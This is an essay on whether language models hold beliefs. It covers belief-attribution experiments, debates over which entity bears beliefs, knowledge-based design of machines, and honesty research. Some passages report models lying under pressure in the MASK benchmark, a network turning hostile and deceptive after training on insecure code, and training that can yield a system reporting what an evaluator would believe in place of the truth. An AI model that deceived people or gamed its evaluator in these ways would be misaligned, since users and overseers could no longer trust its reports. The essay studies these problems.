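Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases of each kind and gave each of the nine models sixteen prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely something was, with the answer to be given as a number, a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve expressed four cut-offs in three ways each. For patients, the three ways were the threshold instruction, the matching bet, and a statement of how many times as bad it was to miss a sick patient as to test a healthy one.

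### Why the link between belief and action needs limits

Smolin and Wilder assign each case a number *z* between 0 and 1. When a prompt asks for a probability, the model's answer should be close to *z*. For yes-or-no decisions they use a formula that is equivalent to

odds of "yes" = (odds of *z* ÷ odds of *t*)ᵇ

The odds of *z* are *z* ÷ (1 − *z*). *t* is the value of *z* at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and *b*, which must be positive, determines how sharply the answers change around that point. Suppose that for some prompt *t* is 0.2 and *b* is 2. The model will then say yes about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1, and about 88 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.4. With a much larger *b*, it would almost always say no when *z* is below 0.2 and yes when *z* is above 0.2.

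They set aside a fifth of the cases for testing and estimated *t* and *b* from the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

Without limits on the formula, a good fit would mean very little. We could write thirteen yes-or-no decisions as binary digits after a point, which gives a number between 0 and 1 that contains every decision. Such a number would fit even a model that decided by tossing coins. We can exclude that model by using *z* to predict answers that played no part in working it out. A model that screened exactly those patients it had called healthy would still be perfectly predictable, though not from a belief that they were ill. Requiring *b* to be positive excludes this model, because a higher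 *z* must then make screening more likely.

The formula also requires *z* to explain everything the answers about a case have in common. If a model had a separate tendency to screen old people regardless of what it believed about their kidneys, its decisions about an old patient would be more alike than *z* could explain.

In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder gives the general reason for such limits. Any behaviour fits some set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing them to a system is useful only when measured against a standard of what a rational agent would believe and do.

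A strict formula could also miss real structure, so Smolin and Wilder tried looser ones. They gave each case two numbers instead of one, and allowed a more flexible relationship between *z* and the decisions. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions. They also checked whether a decision revealed anything about the patient's true state that *z* did not, which would mean the model was using evidence that the supposed belief left out. For the most capable models, this extra information was small, below 5 per cent on the scale they used.

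### Strong and weak models

To score the predictions, Smolin and Wilder took pairs of cases and counted how often the prediction put them in the right order. Guessing would be right half the time. For highly capable models, the predictions were right between 80 and 95 per cent of the time and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions did much worse for weaker models, and their accuracy broadly followed the models' ranking on an independent index of ability. The strongest models came close to always answering "no" below some value of *z* and "yes" above it, while the weak ones only became somewhat more likely to answer "yes" as *z* rose.

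Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting answers to kinds of question that had played no part in fitting the formula. They fitted it to two of the three ways of stating a cut-off, for example thresholds and costs, and predicted the answers to the third, in this case bets. They also fitted it to two subjects and predicted the third, and finally changed the subject and the wording together. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. So someone who had studied how such a model decides about patients and survey experiments could predict its bets about werewolves fairly well, given some of its other answers about the same player. Predictions for less capable models became significantly worse. Even for strong models, predictions of Werewolf decisions from the answers about likelihood accounted for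 less of the variation when the formula came from other subjects.

Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. A doctor who wants to know what such a model thinks about a patient can therefore ask it. A weak model's stated probability is a much poorer guide.

Weak models also contradicted themselves when the wording changed, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction about a threshold. Smolin and Wilder don't take this as proof that the models lack beliefs, because the models' answers to both kinds of prompt still rose with the same *z*. The effect of wording was largely absent in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for it.

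When comparing the models, Smolin and Wilder kept only cases in which they could read all sixteen answers automatically. That was every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta. If Llama's unreadable answers were also its most muddled ones, the real gap between the models was larger than the reported one.

### Interpretationists and representationalists

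The prompts, the formula and the observers were the same for all nine models, yet attributing beliefs worked well for some models and badly for others. The attributions must therefore depend partly on the models, although Smolin and Wilder chose the standard the models had to meet.

In a 2025 paper, *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. In a comment on a blog post by pauldfr, Goldstein called this "objective interpretationism" and compared beliefs with tectonic plates. Plates exist if they belong to the best theory of geology, and they belong to it if they help explain the geological data. Goldstein thinks beliefs likewise exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour, even if no structured internal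 representation corresponds to them.

The post replied that geologists infer that plates exist as causes of earthquakes. It is less clear that a belief with no internal representation could be a cause in the same way. Goldstein might answer, following Dennett, that a pattern can explain behaviour without being a separate part of the machine.

An interpretationist may still want more than Smolin and Wilder's test. A hospital could write a program that uses a formula to calculate the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and weight, then compares the result with whatever cut-off the prompt implies. It would pass the kidney test perfectly. It still wouldn't have beliefs under the condition that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find in Dennett, because we can explain its behaviour just as well by reading the formula. Nobody can explain a language model's behaviour by reading its billions of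 weights. The kidney program also couldn't answer questions about werewolves, so the transfer between subjects is better evidence of belief than the high scores within each one.

For a representationalist, the study leaves the main question open. Each model received the sixteen prompts separately and usually had to write out its reasoning before answering. Nothing passed from one answer to the next, so the model may have worked out the patient's risk afresh each time. In that case, *z* would summarise the conclusions the reasoning tends to reach and need not correspond to any single internal state. Block's lookup table would also pass the test if it stored suitable answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

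The results still matter to representationalists, because most of them think that belief requires stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. Goldstein and Levinstein's paper is mostly about the representations, while Smolin and Wilder supply evidence about the dispositions. Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that methods for finding beliefs inside a network are too fragile to rely on and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder see the two kinds of research as complementary. Their *z* gives researchers a specific state to look for and intervene on, one that varies with *z* from patient to patient.

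### Which thing has the belief

Because the sixteen answers came from separate requests, *z* measures what the trained network tends to conclude about a patient, not what happens in any single conversation. Many philosophers think a belief is more plausibly held by the conversation than by the network.

Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids the dispute about real belief by speaking of "quasi-beliefs", which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He then considers what has these quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe his reasons for rejecting the trained network and the hardware. The network is an abstract mathematical function that stays the same throughout a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits all of them. The hardware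 can change between replies, with a computer in New York producing one and a computer in Texas the next, and each computer serves many other users at the same time.

The remaining candidate for the thing we talk to is the network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware, which Chalmers calls a virtual instance. But a company may switch a conversation from one network to another halfway through, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. Chalmers wants an account in which the thing we talk to survives the switch, so he identifies it with the whole thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this settles the mechanics of a conversation but leaves out phenomenology, meaning what experience, if any, goes with it.

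Goldstein and Lederman reach a similar answer by asking which choice gives the best predictions. On their account, we can predict a conversation fairly well by assuming that something in it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to achieve any goal given in the prompt. No such description works for everything a network does. In the comment, Goldstein blames much of the confusion about role play on people looking for one set of beliefs for the whole model, when each conversation may be an agent with its own beliefs.

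Beckmann and Butlin add evidence from inside the network. A language model stores many intermediate numbers for each word or fragment it processes, and uses them to produce later words. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a pattern of activity for "rabbit" appeared before the new line had begun. The stored numbers carried this plan forward until the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that only the transcript connects one step of a conversation with the next, which he thought too little for a lasting subject. The rabbit example shows that the stored numbers connect the steps too.

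It also gives Beckmann and Butlin a reason to disagree with Chalmers about switching networks. If another network took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words but none of the stored numbers, so it would have to build its own and might finish the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation would contain two minds in succession, at least if minds depend on internal representations. An interpretationist has less reason to count two minds when the replacement behaves much like the original. If the same network moves to another computer, it usually recreates almost exactly the same numbers from the transcript, so the break matters less.

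### Characters

A network can also represent beliefs that we wouldn't attribute to it. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a network has to keep track of what Linda and David each know and want, but it need not share Linda's ignorance.

The helpful assistant that most users meet is also a character of a kind, because developers train the network to produce its behaviour. Beckmann and Butlin use the word "persona" for a character with stable beliefs, values and traits that the network can reproduce in different conversations. They think the assistant qualifies, and that a malicious character probably does too. When researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated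 questions, while a version trained on secure code gave none. The training seems to have moved the network towards a character that already existed in it.

Beckmann and Butlin also studied a persona that Chalmers calls Aura, a name he adopted after people wrote to him about conscious beings they thought had emerged in their long conversations with chatbots. They took a conversation that had led an open model, Qwen 3, to talk like Aura. They left the transcript unchanged and altered only the stored numbers from the model's own earlier turns, in a direction associated with the ordinary assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original numbers and a language model with the altered ones. This was a small experiment on one model, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through the stored numbers.

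If personas matter this much, there are two more candidates for the bearer of beliefs. One is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a chat that drifted from the assistant to Aura would contain two minds. The other is whatever in the network produces a given persona, so every conversation with Aura would involve the same mind. This second view fits the behaviour of someone who loses an account and coaxes Aura back in a new chat. But if one user told Aura that an event had happened and another said it hadn't, Aura would believe both at once. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a mind with many branches could believe different things in each, much as a person believes different things at different times.

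Dividing a conversation by persona is also open to objection, because a change of personality may not produce a new individual. Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker, had a very different personality after an iron rod passed through his head, but most people would say he was the same person. He kept his memories, and a new persona similarly has access to everything stored earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin regard the virtual instance and both persona views as serious candidates and don't choose among them.

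Whether beliefs are attributed to a model or to the character it plays affects what a truth probe measures. Beckmann and Butlin cite one study in which a malicious persona changed a network's internal marks for true and false, and another in which playing a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin, changed them much less. The second result suggests an actor whose own beliefs stay the same, so a single rule for all characters may be wrong. Wilder similarly asks whether a model is a platform that simulates many agents or one agent with its own beliefs underneath the characters. If it is one agent, contradictions between characters might count against its having coherent beliefs, whereas on the platform view they would be no more surprising than disagreements between people.

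### Copies that share part of their reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much belief belongs to the network and how much to the conversation. They asked a model to reason about a case five independent times without giving a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning in five separate copies of the conversation, where the model had to state a probability. They did this for thirty cases in each subject, with DeepSeek V3.2 and the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

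Shared earlier reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers about a case. Copies of the model that shared a piece of reasoning therefore tended to agree more than other copies looking at the same case, but not completely.

Smolin and Wilder then collected twenty pieces of reasoning per case and gave all sixteen prompts after each. They again predicted some answers from others, this time comparing answers given after the same piece of reasoning with answers given after a different piece about the same case. Answers from the same piece were usually better predictors, sometimes much better. Those from a different piece usually still helped, which makes sense if copies of a network begin with similar beliefs and then reason their way to somewhat different ones.

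Two copies with identical weights can read the same patient's profile and come to disagree about whether the patient is ill. Anyone who says that "DeepSeek believes the patient is ill" may be averaging over copies that disagree. But half of the variation remained even among copies that shared their reasoning. Some of this may be randomness in turning a belief into a number. Some may come from further reasoning before the copies answered, which would have left each with a slightly different belief.

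The experiment doesn't separate the conversation from the persona as candidates, because all the copies had the same ordinary task and nothing in the prompts encouraged them to change character. Researchers could test this by moving some copies into a different persona after the shared reasoning. If the answers still clustered by inherited reasoning, that would favour the conversation, whereas clustering by persona would favour the persona. Neither of the two models was the strongest in the study, and a more capable model might reach the same conclusion however its reasoning began. The individual conversation would then matter less for questions like these.

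### How a video changes what people attribute

Smolin and Wilder's observer is a statistical procedure. Ordinary people are easier to influence, as Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, an experiment with 470 American adults who knew little or nothing about AI. They randomly assigned participants to watch one of three videos or no video. The first video described language models as machines that predict the next word, the second described them as tools and gave advice on using them, and the third presented them as companions and compared talking to them with talking to a close friend who cares about you. Each video lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator and similar pictures.

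Participants then rated how capable language models are of forty things, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly capable). The average rating was 3.37 after the companion video and 2.89 in the group that saw no video. The machine and tool videos made no reliable difference, with averages of 2.80 and 2.90. People who were told that a model only predicts words did not attribute noticeably less to it.

Chen and colleagues divided the forty items into three groups, following earlier research. The companion video raised the ratings in all of them:

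| Group of items | Examples | No video | Companion video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | Knowing things, remembering things | 4.58 | 5.05 |
| Heart | Holding beliefs, telling right from wrong | 2.48 | 3.05 |
| Body | Being conscious, getting hungry | 1.63 | 2.00 |

The video mentioned five of the forty items, including knowing things, and ratings for these were about one point higher than without a video. It did not mention holding beliefs. Ratings for the 35 items it left out were about 0.4 points higher, so people had drawn conclusions beyond what the video mentioned.

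People who saw no video also credited language models with knowing things more readily than with holding beliefs. This conflicts with the traditional analysis of knowledge, on which whatever knows something must also believe it. Perhaps they took "holding beliefs" to mean having convictions, or "knowing things" to mean containing information, as a medical library does. Surveys that use only one of the two words may therefore be misleading.

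The experiment measured ratings just after a short video, so it doesn't establish how long the effect lasts or whether people would treat a model differently. The participants were also unusually well educated, with 441 of the 470 holding at least a bachelor's degree. But Chen and colleagues assigned the videos at random and the models were the same for everyone, so the companion video must have caused the difference.

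Other surveys also find people willing to attribute mental states to machines. *The Language Trap* reports a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which two thirds of American adults surveyed attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. This result is closer to the low ratings in the video experiment than it seems, because anyone who chose 2 on a 7-point scale would also be attributing some degree of consciousness. Chen and colleagues compared their own ratings with those from a 2017 study by Kara Weisman and colleagues, and concluded that people now attribute more mental capacities to language models than they did to computers and robots in the earlier study. That comparison can't separate a change in people from a change in machines, since language models can do far more than the robots of 2017.

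In the survey by Fierro and colleagues, philosophers were much more likely than computer scientists to deny that language models know things. People have different ideas of how minds work, and one person may use several, so everyday judgement can't produce agreement about which systems think. The philosopher Butterfill calls this the "Diversity Problem".

### Disagreement among observers

These findings don't show that machine belief is observer-relative. If a video led people to overestimate how heavy a steel block was, the block's mass would still be intrinsic. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes, and viewers described the shapes as if they had goals, though they had none. Agreement among observers wouldn't show that machine belief is intrinsic either, since almost everyone agrees that a twenty-dollar bill is money, and being money is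 observer-relative.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs to language models gives us some reason to accept that the models have beliefs. The video experiment weakens that reason, because it suggests that a few minutes of video can change the practice while the models stay the same. It then matters more whether the attributions help anyone to predict the models.

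A bill stops being money when people no longer treat it as money, although the paper is unchanged. If everyone stopped attributing beliefs to GPT-5.6 Terra, its answers about each patient would still fit a single number. An interpretationist who identifies the belief with that pattern will say that the belief is still there. Someone who thinks machine belief is like money could reply that the pattern corresponds only to the paper. But acceptance by shopkeepers gives the paper the power to buy things, so this person would have to explain what acceptance by observers adds to the pattern, which no survey of opinions can do.

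Observers can also cause a model's beliefs to change, as parents do with their children's beliefs. Someone who has heard that language models are caring friends may talk to one for weeks until it behaves like Aura. The person's attitude has then affected what the model says, and perhaps what it believes, but the resulting belief need not depend on anyone's interpretation.

A more informative experiment would combine the two designs. Researchers could show the videos to different groups, give everyone the same sample of answers from a strong model and a weak one, and ask them to attribute beliefs to each model and predict its further answers. If people in every group attributed more definite beliefs to the strong model, they would be responding to a real difference between the models. If the companion group predicted worse than the others because of the beliefs it attributed, an interpretationist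 could say that those attributions were mistaken.

To provide evidence that belief is observer-relative, a study would have to find two groups that attribute incompatible beliefs to the same model but predict its answers equally well, including its answers on new subjects and after changes to its internal activity. Neither group could need more exceptions or ad hoc explanations than the other. This is Dennett's case of Brown and Jones, applied to a machine that researchers can copy and question as often as they like. Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to make predictions, and Smolin and Wilder did not look for a rival set of beliefs that predicted the answers as well as theirs.

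## Knowledge and belief as requirements in the design of AI systems

Engineers often have to describe what a machine knows before anyone has settled whether it has real beliefs. They do this to find faults, to describe programs not yet written, and to work out what a component must know before it can safely act.

### Finding a fault

McCarthy described a heating fault in his house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs controlled the flow of hot water to each floor, and another thermostat controlled when the furnace heated the water. When it became too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Both guesses were wrong, because the system had tried to turn off the hot water but a valve was stuck.

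Thinking about what the thermostats believed was still useful. A false belief suggests a faulty thermometer, which anyone can test by hanging another one beside it. If the belief is true and the room still overheats, the fault is probably in whatever carries out the thermostat's commands. McCarthy thought that people who maintain large programs can reason in the same way. If a shared computer won't run someone's program, the operating system may believe that this person has used up their quota, or that the program has only just had its turn. A programmer can test these guesses with little understanding of the code and, after finding the false belief, only needs to look at how the system stores it and what caused it.

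The heating system couldn't turn off the water, but McCarthy saw no reason to say that it knew this. He solved the problem by switching everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system was physically able to do this too. McCarthy concluded that a better controller "would know whether the actions it attempted succeeded", report its failures and adapt to them.

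An engineer could meet this requirement by putting a flow meter on the pipe. Without a meter, the controller is in the same state just after a command whether the command succeeded or failed, so its next action can't depend on the outcome. It could instead check whether the floor was still getting warmer an hour later, but sunshine might also explain that. To find out whether a controller meets McCarthy's requirement, an engineer has to find out which situations it can tell apart, which doesn't require a theory of mind.

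### Describing a program before it exists

Designers also use the word "knowledge" to discuss what a program could do before they have worked out how to make it do it. Newell, who defined knowledge by the rational behaviour it makes possible, thought this was one of the word's main uses. In his example from speech recognition, a designer might say that "this table holds the knowledge of co-articulation effects". Co-articulation is the way neighbouring sounds change each other. The *k* in "key" is made further forward in the mouth than the *k* in "cool". According to Newell, the remark implies that some process could take the table as input and choose actions because of what the table contains. Perhaps nobody has written that process yet, and it may turn out to be too slow to use.

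Such a remark can be false even before any code is written. If the table has only one entry for *k*, with no information about the surrounding sounds, no process could derive the difference between "key" and "cool" from it, and a colleague could reject the table for that reason.

The speech recognition program Hearsay-II was built around this idea. It consisted of modules called knowledge sources, each responsible for one subject, such as grammar or the sounds of English. They worked together by reading and changing a shared record of the sentence. Newell called the idea "seductive", because designers could start by listing what the program needed to know and then look for a way to encode each item.

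He also warned that describing a module by what it knows treats it as a small intelligent agent, and that data and procedures have to replace every such description in a finished program. A designer who writes that a module "knows when the speaker has finished" has stated a problem without solving it. The description also leaves out speed, so a program that has to answer within a second needs a time limit in its specification.

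### Knowledge in distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers or other components act on information that reaches them at different times. Since the 1980s, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and others have developed a mathematical theory of what such components know. In *Reasoning about Knowledge*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) apply this theory to people, robots and databases, and say that it is useful to ascribe knowledge "even to wires".

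The theory starts with every possible history of the system. At each moment in a history, each component has a local state, which is the information it can use to choose its next action. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation the component can't distinguish from the actual one, meaning every moment, in any possible history, at which it has the same local state as it has now. The actual situation is one of these, so a component can't know anything false.

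In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) illustrates the definition of knowledge with a bedside lamp's switch. When the switch is off, it knows that the lamp is dark. When it is on, it knows that the lamp is lit, but only if the bulb, plug and cord work in every possible history. Moses calls this definition "completely external". It applies to a ten-line program whose author never thought about knowledge, and it doesn't require a component to work out what it knows.

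Under this definition, a phone that stores the product of two large prime numbers therefore knows what the primes are, because no other pair of primes has that product, even though calculating them might take longer than the age of the universe. For this reason, Moses says that designers have to get the necessary information to the component and make sure that the component can detect when it has that information.

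### A robot that must stop in time

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) describes a standard example. A robot starts at position 0 on a straight track. At each step it either moves one position to the right or stays where it is, and it has no control over which. Its sensor gives its position but may be wrong by one in either direction. The robot's only action is to stop, after which it never moves again. It has to stop at position 2, 3 or 4.

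One solution is for the robot to stop as soon as its sensor reads 3 or more. Such a reading means the robot is at 2 or beyond, so it never stops too early. It also never goes past 4, because the sensor always reads at least 3 at 4.

A reading of exactly 3 guarantees that the robot is at 2, 3 or 4, but a robot that stops only at that reading may never stop, because the sensor may skip 3. If the sensor reads 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, the robot rolls past the target area.

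We can use the definition to work out what the robot knows under each rule, assuming that its local state is just its current reading:

| Reading | Possible positions if it stops at exactly 3 | Knows it is in the target area? | Possible positions if it stops at 3 or more | Knows it is in the target area? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | No | 1, 2, 3 | No |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
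| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | No | 3, 4 | Yes |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | No | 4 | Yes |

A reading of 4 gives the robot knowledge under one rule but not the other. A robot that stops at 3 or more never reaches position 5, so a reading of 4 can't come from there. Designers want the robot's knowledge to determine its actions, but those actions also affect what it knows.

Because of this circle, both rules correctly carry out the instruction to stop when the robot knows that it is in the target area, as van der Meyden points out in *Knowledge-Based Programs*. A robot that stops only at 3 doesn't know that it is in the target area when the sensor reads 4, so it is right not to stop. The instruction guarantees that the robot will never stop outside the target area, but designers who also want to guarantee that it stops at some point must add that requirement.

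Some instructions of this kind are impossible to carry out. Van der Meyden's example is a program that controls one bit, which starts at 0, and is told to set the bit to 1 if it knows that the bit will never be 1. If the program never sets the bit, it knows that the bit will never be 1, so it should set it. If it does set the bit, it didn't know that the bit would never be 1, so it shouldn't have set it.

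Designers write instructions in terms of what a robot knows because the same instruction can work with different equipment. In *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, Huang and van der Meyden (2016) have two robots approach each other on a track numbered from 0 to 10. Robot A moves right from 0 until it knows that it is at 2 or beyond. Robot B moves left from 10 for as long as it knows that A will never reach the position B is about to enter. These instructions stay the same when the sensors change, although the numbers in the robots' programs differ. With perfect sensors, A stops at 2 and B at 3. With sensors that may be wrong by one, A stops somewhere from 2 to 4 and B somewhere from 5 to 7.

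### Whether this knowledge depends on the observer

Knowledge in this sense is not intrinsic. Suppose oil on the track lets the robot slide two positions at once. A robot that stops when it reads 3 or more could read 2 at position 3 and then slide to 5, where it might read 4. The robot can therefore no longer know from a reading of 4 that it is in the target area, although nothing inside it has changed.

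Engineers choose which histories count as possible, which may make the robot's knowledge look observer-relative. If they allow for lightning damaging the sensor, the robot never knows where it is. But they can choose wrongly, because what can happen on the track doesn't depend on what they think. If they ignore the oil, they will say that the robot knows it is in the target area when it has in fact stopped at 5.

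Designers still have to choose which unlikely events to ignore. A specification can settle this by listing them, just as a bridge specification gives the heaviest load the bridge has to carry. Two engineers who use the same list will then agree about what the robot knows. They can also test the list by watching the robot, because a reading of 4 at position 5 would show that they had left something out.

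### Knowing the preconditions of an action

In Moses's example, a bank requires its cash machines to pay only customers who have enough money. Alice has enough, but the machine has lost contact with the bank and doesn't pay her. The bank's rule doesn't mention knowledge, but the machine would have been in the same state if Alice's account had been empty, so paying her would risk breaking the rule.

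Moses generalises this as the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. If some fact is a necessary condition for an agent to perform an action, then knowing that fact is also a necessary condition for performing it. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an agent acts without knowing that the condition holds.
2. By the definition of knowledge, there is a possible situation in which the agent has the same local state and the condition fails.
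3. The agent's local state determines whether it acts, so it acts in that situation too.
4. The condition was therefore not necessary after all.

The third step is an assumption. Moses calls actions that satisfy it "conscious", meaning only that they depend on the agent's local state, not that the agent has experiences.

The principle specifies what designers should look for, but finding it can take some thought. In another of Moses's examples, four computers stand in a row, each with a number, and the first has to print the largest number and nothing else. It has 75, and the second computer reports that it has 100. The first can't print 100 yet, because the third might have 150. But if each computer, starting from the far end, passes on the larger of its own number and the one it has received, the same message is enough for the first computer to print 100. The first computer can even know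 that its own number is the largest without receiving a message. If all the computers start together, messages take one tick of a clock, and each computer passes on only numbers larger than any it has sent before, then any number larger than 75 would arrive by the third tick. If none has arrived by then, the first computer can print 75.

Actions that have to happen at exactly the same time require knowledge about what others know. If several offices have to change their copies of a database simultaneously after an order arrives, each has to know that the order has arrived, know that the others know, know that the others know that everyone knows, and so on without end. Moses proves this by applying his principle repeatedly. In some networks, the offices can never reach this state, so designers who discover the requirement early can avoid attempting a design that cannot work.

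Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, apply similar ideas to people who supervise machines. As long as a car's warning light for brake fluid is off, the driver knows that the fluid is above the critical level, but not whether it is leaking. If the light may be broken, the driver doesn't know that the fluid is above that level either. Moses and Shamo propose that an operator's knowledge should be sound, meaning that whatever the operator is said to know is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always recognise when the system is breaking its specifications. Because people don't draw every possible conclusion from what they see, Moses and Shamo also limit how many inferences an operator can make at a given moment. A dashboard would therefore fail their test if the driver needed pencil and paper to work out the danger.

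### Descriptions and mechanisms

Clancey, who argued that knowledge can't be stored, accused designers of confusing an observer's description of an agent with a mechanism inside it. A programmer of the heating system could easily do this by creating a variable called VALVE_CLOSED and setting it to "true" whenever the controller sends the command to close the valve. The program would then contain a statement that the valve was closed, even if hot water was still flowing through it.

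But a requirement about knowledge would expose this mistake. The variable is true whether the valve has closed or stuck, so by Moses's definition the controller doesn't know that the valve has closed. The robot that stops at 3 or more does satisfy a requirement about knowledge, although it only compares a number with 3 and contains no statement about what it knows. The requirement describes what the mechanism has to achieve, and the mechanism doesn't have to contain that description. Clancey's complaint is more damaging to designers who hope to produce intelligence by writing down in advance everything an agent should know.

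The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that had no central model of the world. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he describes Herbert, which wandered around offices collecting empty drink cans. One part of Herbert looked for cans and drove the robot until its arm was in front of one. It sent the arm no signal that it had found a can. Instead, the arm's controller monitored the wheels and made the arm reach when they stopped turning. Brooks thought a robot does better by repeatedly sensing the world than by consulting a description of it.

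Herbert shows that designers don't always need to build in representations, but requirements about knowledge can still be useful. Suppose that the robot's arm must never reach while the robot is moving. By Moses's principle, the controller must know that the robot is standing still whenever the arm reaches, and reliable wheel sensors give it that knowledge. Whether the controller also knows that a can is in front of the robot depends on whether the robot ever stops for another reason, such as a person blocking its way. If it does, the arm will sometimes reach for nothing, and the designer has to decide whether that matters.

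A representationalist would deny that Herbert's arm believes anything, and the theory of distributed systems doesn't require it to. The theory uses a much weaker kind of knowledge than the traditional one, which includes belief. This weaker kind works for valves and cash machines, but it can't be used to define honesty, because an honest speaker may be mistaken, whereas a component can't know anything false. Requiring a language model to be honest therefore requires a notion of belief that allows for error.

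### Honesty as a requirement on language models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution requires Claude to be honest, which includes not asserting what it believes to be false. This standard is stricter than the one many people apply to themselves, since it rules out even white lies. It covers only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay or play a character at a user's request without lying.

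The referee who wrongly distrusted his linesmen made a false but honest call. A statement can also be true but dishonest, as it would be if Claude wrongly believed that a healthy patient had kidney disease but told the doctor that the patient was healthy because the doctor seemed to hope so.

In 2025, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced the MASK benchmark, which is designed to measure honesty and accuracy separately. They give a model a reason to lie, for example by making it a public relations assistant for a company with something to hide, and record what it says. In separate conversations, they ask the model about the same matter in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They count the model as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts that belief, and as accurate if the belief matches the facts. They don't count a refusal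 to answer as a lie.

Ren and colleagues found that larger models had more accurate beliefs but were no more honest. A test that only compared statements with facts could have missed this, because a model that knows more will usually make fewer false statements when it has no reason to lie.

MASK depends on the neutral answers being sincere, so a model that told the same lie in every conversation would pass. The benchmark also assumes that the pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. If a prompt persuaded the model that the company had done nothing wrong, its denial would be a mistake, but MASK would count it as a lie. Smith and colleagues raised this difficulty for lie detectors in general. Designers can reduce it by writing prompts that give the model a motive for lying but no evidence about the matter.

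### Questions that nobody can check

Honesty matters most when a system knows more than its users do. The problem of getting such a system to report what it believes is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people asking. Friedl and colleagues proved in June 2026 that a large class of training methods can't guarantee a solution.

They represent an agent's beliefs as a model of how events cause one another, with a probability for each possible outcome. When someone asks about a quantity *Y*, such as tomorrow's weather, the answer *y* is honest if

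P(*Y* = *y*, given what the agent observes) ≥ P(*Y* = *ŷ*, given what the agent observes)

for every other possible answer *ŷ*, where the probabilities are the agent's own. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. This is a weaker requirement than it may seem. If the agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, and rain and fog 0.3 each, "sunshine" is an honest answer, although the agent thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. Designers who also want to know how confident the agent is need a further requirement.

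Friedl and colleagues define a truthful answer as one that is correct. Honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer and the agent understands its environment well enough to use them. Rewarding true answers can also encourage honesty in an agent that lacks some of this information. For example, if a referee earns a bonus for every call that a perfect video review confirms, he does best by always making the call he thinks is most likely to be right.

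But real reviewers aren't perfect. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, developers train a system to classify code as correct or incorrect, using examples labeled by a human engineer. Suppose the examples are easy enough for the engineer to label them all correctly. One system may learn to classify code by whether it is correct, and another by whether the engineer would think it is correct. Both give the same answers throughout training and receive the same rewards. When they are later given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, the first classifies it as incorrect and the second classifies it as correct.

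The impossibility theorem generalises this example. If a training method does not distinguish between systems that do equally well in training, it may produce the second kind of system, even if the training contains no mistakes. A related theorem shows that if the training contains mistakes in a pattern the system can learn, every system that performs as well as possible will be of the second kind, because repeating the mistakes increases its reward. Random mistakes do less harm, since a system can't predict them and may still do best by being honest.

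The main result depends on several assumptions:

- The reward reflects the evaluator's best guess about the answer.
- The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one possible situation outside the training examples.
- The training method doesn't favour one successful system over another.
- The people and the system divide the world into the same quantities, and each question clearly refers to one of them.
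- The system is never wrong about what it directly observes.

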